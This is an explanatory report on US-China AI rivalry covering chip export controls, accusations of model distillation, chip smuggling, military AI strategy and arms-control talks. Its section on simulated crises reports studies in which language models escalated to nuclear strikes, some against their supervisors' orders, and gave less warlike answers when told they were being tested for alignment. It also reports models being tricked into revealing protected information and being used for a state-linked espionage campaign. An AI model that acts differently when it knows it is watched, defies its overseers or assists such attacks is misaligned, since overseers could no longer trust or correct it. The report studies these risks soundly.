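In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the announcement, which came with new warnings about diversion and the use of Chinese AI chips. But the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, during which companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions for compliance", as the law firm Pillsbury puts it.

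US policy on chip sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the administration required licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December Trump announced that China could also buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) calls this a significant change from the policy applied to high-end chips since 2022.

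Trump gave commercial reasons, citing jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, while Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

BIS then began to close the routes for getting chips through other countries. On 31 May 2026 it stated that a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, needs a licence wherever it operates. This had been the law since November 2023, according to Quartz (2026), but it was unclear whether Chinese firms in countries like Malaysia had been buying chips without a licence.

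Chinese companies could still rent chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule restricting this. Under the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, and those that already exceed it have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

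The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. This leaves the administration with detailed controls on the machines that run AI models but no equivalent controls on the models themselves.

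Washington has cleared individual Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, about a hundred times the amount that triggers the new requirement for foreign data centres. Both policies involve licences, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to explain both by a single view of how much compute in Chinese hands is dangerous.

### China's countermeasures

China has answered with controls of its own. In April 2025, during that year's trade war, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. In October it announced much wider rules that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The rules closely resembled the American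 ones on foreign-made products. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year.

The threat appears to have worked as leverage. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* names Xi's "crippling ban" on rare earths as one reason Trump wanted to keep the trade truce in an election year. New mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open, China can quickly hurt American industry. But the leverage lasts only as long as the shortage, and Axios describes both governments as working hard to reduce their dependence on each other.

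Beijing also discourages its companies from buying the American chips that Washington allows. In 2025 Chinese regulators warned firms against the H20. In 2026 Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200 (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By July there had been "very few" deliveries, according to an American trade official, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

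China is short of compute, yet it turned away as many as 750,000 good chips, several times Huawei's expected output for 2025. Beijing may want to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic firms, which will improve faster if large companies have to use their products. It may also fear dependence on the United States. Harding cites a report that a Chinese order for Boeing aircraft was in trouble in July because Beijing did not want to rely on support that Washington could later cut off, and the same worry applies to chips. Chinese companies could also still rent American chips in Southeast Asia at the time, so turning chips away at the border did less harm.

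### The dispute over copied models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on its answers, so that the weaker model learns to respond similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. That helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot one account at a time. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to a House committee the same month.

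In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The entities used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked models into revealing protected information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios named no companies. He also conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

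The memo promised mostly information sharing and better defences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further a day earlier, advancing a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, along with the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They recommended that American companies look for suspicious usage, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful.

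Some details in the advisory are unreliable. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, and R1 itself dates from January 2025. These discrepancies do not disprove the main accusation, which several companies and agencies have made, with figures for accounts and exchanges. There is much less support for the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development, because none of the published figures measure how much weaker the Chinese models would be without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the sector as a whole.

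China rejects the charge. After the April memo, its foreign ministry called the claims groundless and a smear on the country's achievements, WTOP (2026) reports. In September, a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds a complaint that Washington was tying the interests of a few companies to national security, and that those companies impose unfair terms on users, including broad geographic restrictions. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a similar view, attributing the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially with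 open-source models.

The charge of double standards is only partly convincing. A developer that publishes a model's weights for others to adapt has agreed to most later uses of them, while Anthropic's terms of service forbid the use it complained of. But the companies making the accusations compete with the accused and would gain from sanctions against them. Anthropic also objects on security grounds, saying that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. That concern would apply to any open-weight model with weak safeguards, however its developer had trained it.

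Chip controls may also encourage distillation. A developer with too few chips has more reason to buy answers from a stronger model and train its own model on them, since the stronger model's owner has already done most of the computing.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang publicly acknowledged the problem.

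Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into chip diversion, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report that draws on CNN. Huang told the senators that he learned of the investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang had briefly lost his job in November over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive who, American officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency.

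Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law but could not control where its chips went after a sale. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). This is plausible, but it fits badly with Nvidia's earlier certainty that no diversion was taking place. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators of both parties were unpersuaded and that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

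The hearing produced no figure for the number of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mainly because outsiders have little information about the smuggling.

Legal rental may have mattered more. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) notes that lawmakers worried about remote access as well as intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Reuters reports that "billions of dollars' worth" of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used while Commerce delayed its replacement rule. Whether all of this was legal is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the November rule about the status of earlier arrangements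 "significant but contestable".

### Do the controls work?

An export control works if Chinese developers would have better AI without it. Comparing today's American and Chinese models cannot show whether this is true, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls. A small gap between the models might mean that the controls have failed, or that China would be ahead without them.

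The best evidence that the controls have an effect is how much trouble Chinese companies go to to get around them. They have rented chips in other countries, and buyers have paid smugglers more than an ordinary dealer would charge. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Harding's analysts expect the chip shortage to last another two or three years.

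Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek's efficiency. The company reported that it trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. The American security agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek said that the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments. V3 is an uncertain example of success without American hardware, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 limit.

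Efficiency gains do not necessarily make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose American developers have 10 units of compute and Chinese developers have 2, and a new method doubles what everyone can do with each unit. The effective amounts become 20 and 4, but the ratio is still five to one. China closes the gap only if its developers find methods that American developers do not use, which is difficult when so many Chinese companies publish their work.

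However, efficiency gains can defeat a control meant to deny a rival a particular ability. If designing a certain cyberweapon takes 4 effective units, Chinese developers could not do it before the new method but can afterwards. The same control may therefore preserve a lead without denying the rival a weapon. American officials usually cite both aims, so each side of the debate can easily find evidence that it is right.

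Smuggling and rental weaken the controls but do not make them useless. If the middle estimate for 2024 is about right, smugglers brought in fewer chips than two of the approved H200 buyers could have bought legally. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support and are hard to assemble into one very large cluster without attracting attention. Rented chips have neither drawback, so the November rule could have a larger effect than stricter policing of smugglers. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

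The most serious long-term objection to the chip controls is that they encourage China to replace American chips with its own. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to compete for, and analysts Harding quotes expect a "tidal wave" of cheap Chinese compute on world markets once the shortage ends. But Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry well before the controls began in October 2022, and in 2026 it kept out American chips that it was free to buy. This suggests that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, although the controls probably made it more urgent and persuaded companies to cooperate.

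On balance, the controls seem to have delayed China's AI development. They have limited how much compute Chinese companies can use, but their effect on the quality of those companies' best models is smaller and less certain. How much the delay matters depends on when one expects the important advances in AI. Two or three years would matter a great deal to someone who expects them before 2030, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades would have more reason to worry about the chip industry China will have by the end of it.

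### When a control becomes a bargaining chip

Governments can use a security restriction in negotiations by offering to relax it. Reuters notes that Trump often announces "punitive tech threats or action" shortly before meeting Chinese leaders. The November rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, fits this pattern.

Domestic politics explains the timing at least as well. Huang had resigned a week before, and Lutnick was under pressure because Commerce had apparently tolerated smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier in the month, according to the ChinaTechNews report. Unusually, Commerce announced that others had written its rule. BIS (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and says it should stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions on "super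 intelligence (SI)" chips. SI has been the administration's official name for AI since September.

Some evidence also suggests that chips are not simply up for trade. Stan reports that, according to the US trade representative, the two sides did not discuss export controls at the Beijing summit in May. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths in Shenzhen. The clearest case of trading is the H200 decision, in which the US government accepted a share of the revenue. That payment does not reduce any danger the chips pose to American security, and if they pose none, it is hard to see why the presumption of denial was necessary.

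The Dutch government gives up sales of ASML's machines to China at Washington's request, on the grounds that Chinese access would endanger everyone. It has less reason to keep doing so if Washington allows sales of its own restricted products in exchange for a percentage. Beijing may also conclude that pressure over rare earths can loosen any American restriction. Harding therefore urges Trump to reject any deal that weakens the existing controls.

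A control that no concession could lift would have a different weakness, because it would give China no reason to concede anything. Washington can reasonably offer to relax a restriction if China removes the danger that justified it, for instance by accepting inspections. The problem is relaxing it in exchange for something unrelated to that danger, such as soybean purchases or a share of revenue.

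Uncertainty also undermines Kessler's case for sales, which assumes that Chinese companies will come to rely on American technology. Suppose an American chip is worth 10 to a Chinese company if supplies continue and 3 if Washington cuts them off halfway through a project, while a Chinese chip is worth 6 either way. If the probability of a cut-off is *q*, the American chip is worth 10 − 7*q* on average, so the company should buy Chinese once *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Each time Washington reverses its policy or threatens to withhold chips, the company has reason to raise its estimate of *q*, which makes China less likely to become dependent on American chips.

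Data centre operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain their licences. The US-China trade truce expires in January. Both leaders have agreed to maintain it, but their governments will have to settle the terms at about the time BIS is deciding on the licence applications.

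## How does rivalry shape military plans for AI?

The United States restricts chip exports to China partly to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, but both countries' armed forces are already going ahead with plans to use AI. The United States, China and Russia all want AI to speed up decisions, guide cheap autonomous weapons and analyse intelligence. They differ in how much they publish about their plans and how much of the technology they have used in combat.

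### What the three militaries want

The United States publishes the most about its military AI plans. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed a strategy to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force through seven projects (Department of War, 2026). Swarm Forge is meant to find new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons. Agent Network is building AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial models. Hegseth calls military AI a race but identifies the opponents only as "adversaries".

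In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is still a plan. The target date for its first operational capability is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), and a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress.

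American deliveries of military AI can fall far short of plans. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, described immense technical and staffing challenges, and by the deadline the armed forces had received hundreds. Money is not the main constraint, since the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 alone. The most widely used American military AI is Maven, which helps analysts find targets in images and other data. A US official said in 2024 that it had helped choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

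Chinese strategists call their goal "intelligentized" warfare. In their account, armies first mechanised, with engines and armour, and then "informatized", by networking sensors, weapons and headquarters. In the third stage, AI interprets sensor data, recommends or makes decisions, and steers the weapons. The side whose algorithms adapt faster should be able to beat a force with more ships and aircraft. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon", and the Communist Party has since told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to pursue all three stages together. The PLA is due to largely complete its modernisation by 2035.

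Rivalry with the United States explains only part of China's interest in military AI. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers publish complaints about officers who cannot judge a situation or make decisions under pressure. Software that recommends decisions would help such officers against any enemy.

Outsiders know much less about what the PLA has in service. At a parade in September 2025 it showed large uncrewed submarines and drones designed to fly beside crewed fighters, but observers cannot tell from the parade how much these vehicles do without an operator. China's published defence budget gives no figure for AI. In 2021, CSET researchers estimated from purchasing records that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and spending has probably risen a great deal since.

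Russia has few advanced chips, and its most important military uses of AI are fairly simple. In Ukraine, both armies fly drones with software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that it had found an Nvidia computing module in the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets on its own. Russia has also set up a separate branch for uncrewed forces. Russia's push towards autonomy comes more from electronic warfare at the front than from fear of losing a technology race to the United States.

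Cyber operations are the hardest area to compare because all three governments keep them secret. None of Hegseth's seven projects is openly about cyber operations, although the strategy has classified annexes. China created a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024 without explaining how it would use AI. But Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

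### How haste can turn a mistake into a war

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and his strategy leaves less time for checking. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The newest commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. The Department of War will measure how fast it deploys AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but the strategy does not require it to count false alarms.

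The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO study covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials also told GAO that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Fear of falling behind could lead to weaker checks like these, but neither finding shows that rivalry is the cause. Budgets or slow hiring could also explain the unfilled posts.

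Congress limits what the department can do, because the board cannot waive statutes. Courtney writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers must meet Hegseth's demand for speed while obeying binding provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

Faster weapons on both sides can weaken human review, even if nobody abolishes it, by leaving less time for it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the warning. He doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

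Officers may miss more false alarms when they have less time to check them. As a rough illustration, suppose a warning system mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 assessments and makes 500 assessments a day during a crisis. It would raise a false alarm about every 20 days. If officers have ten minutes to check each alarm and catch 95% of the false ones, they would miss one about every 400 days. If they have one minute and catch only half, they would miss one about every 40 days.

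An uncaught software error becomes dangerous when the other side reacts to it. The rival sees aircraft taking off or a drone opening fire, but not the fault that caused it. If the rival also uses automated systems, it may respond before either government can explain what happened. Leaders may understand this risk and still speed up their own responses, because they fear that the slower side will lose its forces before it can decide what to do. This is a security dilemma, since each side protects itself by acting faster, which leaves the other less time to respond.

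### Could AI make mistakes less likely?

AI could also prevent mistakes that people make under pressure. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computer system showed it climbing. A program that flagged the contradiction might have saved everyone on board. More precise weapons can also hit a military target with a smaller explosion, and so kill fewer civilians nearby.

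Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think. If a government has ten minutes to decide, and software does in one minute what took analysts nine, its leaders have nine minutes to think instead of one. The benefit depends on whether they use the extra time to check the evidence or to strike sooner. A government that believes "speed wins", as Hegseth puts it, will be tempted to strike sooner.

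Greater accuracy can make up for some lost time, but it may have to improve a lot. In the calculation above, the warning system would need to make a tenth as many errors to offset the cut from ten minutes to one. That may be possible for spotting tanks in satellite images, because there are millions of images to train on. It is harder for detecting nuclear attacks, because there are no real nuclear missile exchanges to learn from.

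Better information about a rival's forces can also frighten that rival. A state that uses AI to track its neighbour's troops in detail is less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion. But if the same software can find mobile missile launchers, the neighbour has to worry about losing them in a surprise attack and may plan to use them early. AI is therefore more likely to reduce the risk of war when it improves warning without making a first strike easier.

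### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI systems handle such pressure by having language models play national leaders. In the best-known early experiments, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries, and all escalated to some extent, with occasional nuclear attacks. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models in all three studies are now out of date.

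Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a small one. When one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

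In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely escalated far and lost all four of its matches against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. The sample is small, and if deadlines had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may be partly responsible.

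The games included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. These accidents were catastrophic because the model had already escalated most of the way to total war, whereas an accident during a diplomatic protest would probably have done little harm.

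The rules may have encouraged aggression. Every game ended with a winner, so a losing player had little reason to concede, and in some scenarios one side was told that its opportunity might not come again. Other experiments from 2026 produced very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On crisis questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack between 8% and 23% of the time, but an attack less than 2% of the time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country that could destroy its non-nuclear rival without risk of retaliation. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians.

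GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis between two nuclear powers | Tactical strikes in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a time limit | Tactical strikes in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move against a non-nuclear rival | 93–100% of runs |

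The same model can look restrained in one game and ruthless in another, so none of these figures measures how warlike it is in general. Answers also vary within a single experiment. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, they got the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when the adviser's country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it is not necessarily bias.

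Language also affects whether some models launch. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Models also answer differently when the prompt says they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped. Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception, but a military that relied on openly labelled safety tests could easily buy a model that is more willing to recommend war than it appeared in testing.

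### What the games can show about governments

These experiments cannot predict what Washington or Beijing would do. A real president has advisers, allies, voters and a family who might die in the war. The models played invented countries or answered short questions, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Even a model that imitated past leaders perfectly would have little evidence about nuclear war to draw on, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought one.

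The results are more useful as a warning about advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But models may increasingly write the assessments and draw up the options that leaders choose from. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and a diplomatic note the next, with no new facts, is dangerous even if a person always makes the final decision.

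Testers will also struggle to keep up with the 30-day rule. Jensen and colleagues published their results on GPT-5.2 in August 2026, when Chupilkin was already testing GPT-5.6. A military that replaces its model every few months has to repeat the tests each time, including those for different languages and deadlines, or trust that the new model behaves like the old one.

### The rules so far

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive permits such weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new systems need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the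 deputy secretary can waive that review in urgent cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definition because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

In February 2023 the United States proposed similar principles to other countries in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The declaration calls for testing, training and senior oversight but is not legally binding. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

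Washington launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own non-binding text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) traces how support from the two largest powers disappeared. When that commentary appeared in late February, 40 of the 85 states at the 2026 summit had endorsed that summit's text. The official list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

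| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

Only the United Nations talks in Geneva could produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that includes the major powers. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate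 on autonomous weapons* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), from a newsletter that supports a treaty, reports that the two countries weakened the text one phrase at a time. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of the last day, delegates were discussing "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At two in the morning the draft still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected, and that wording was gone by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

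### Does rivalry explain the refusals?

Rivalry with China does not explain the American refusals very well. Washington endorsed REAIM texts in 2023 and 2024, when it was already restricting China's access to chips, and declined only in 2026. The clearest change in between was a new administration that dislikes international limits on AI. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that strained relations between Washington and Europe also made some countries hesitate to sign in A Coruña.

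In Geneva, the United States and Russia were on the same side. Rivals can share an interest in keeping weapons they both build, though each may want to keep them because of a different opponent. Similarly, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS, including the US allies Britain and France. Military strength seems to explain these votes better than hostility between particular states.

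Pakistan is an exception. It endorsed the 2026 REAIM text although its rival India did not, and it pushed for action in Geneva. Rivalry may lead a weaker state to support limits on military AI because they would constrain its stronger opponent more, which would also make that opponent less willing to accept them.

China's position is harder to interpret. It endorsed the first REAIM text but not the next two, and neither Jurist nor Løvold names it among the states that blocked the Geneva mandate. In earlier talks, China supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody can switch off. Such a ban would let China continue with nearly everything in its plans for intelligentized warfare.

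States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks because of it. Rivalry later drove some members out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave because of the threat from Russia.

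## How do the United States and China compete for partners, and what do other states do?

Many of the countries that want binding rules on AI weapons also want AI for their hospitals, banks and ministries, and few can build all of it themselves. The United States and China compete to supply them, because a customer brings revenue and may also adopt the supplying country's technical standards or vote with it at the United Nations. American suppliers have better chips, and Washington attaches conditions to those chips. Chinese developers release their best models for free, but China has few chips to spare.

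### What the United States offers

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI "stack", meaning chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The department invited groups of companies to propose complete packages and received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). It named the first 33 groups on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will show the chosen packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and the packages get faster export reviews and help with federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

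A complete package suits a government with few engineers, because one group of suppliers has to make everything work together. The packages also exclude Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). A customer that later wanted to replace one layer with a Chinese product might have to rebuild the others.

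The programme may only support sales that companies would have made anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) pointed out in June in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Sales in places American firms had previously ignored would be better evidence of success, but the packages are too new to have produced any.

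Many partners want chips most. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Of these, 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal includes security rules on who can enter the buildings, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. Qatar gets a large AI industry on its territory, but American companies, which answer to American law, will run up to two thirds of it. The 300,000 figure is a ceiling on licences, so Qatar may receive fewer chips.

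Washington also wants partners' minerals, factories and ports. Its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* explains that the declaration is a statement of intent, not a binding treaty.

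A separate AI Opportunity Statement commits its 35 signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Because there are two texts, a government can join the supply-chain work without endorsing the American view of regulation.

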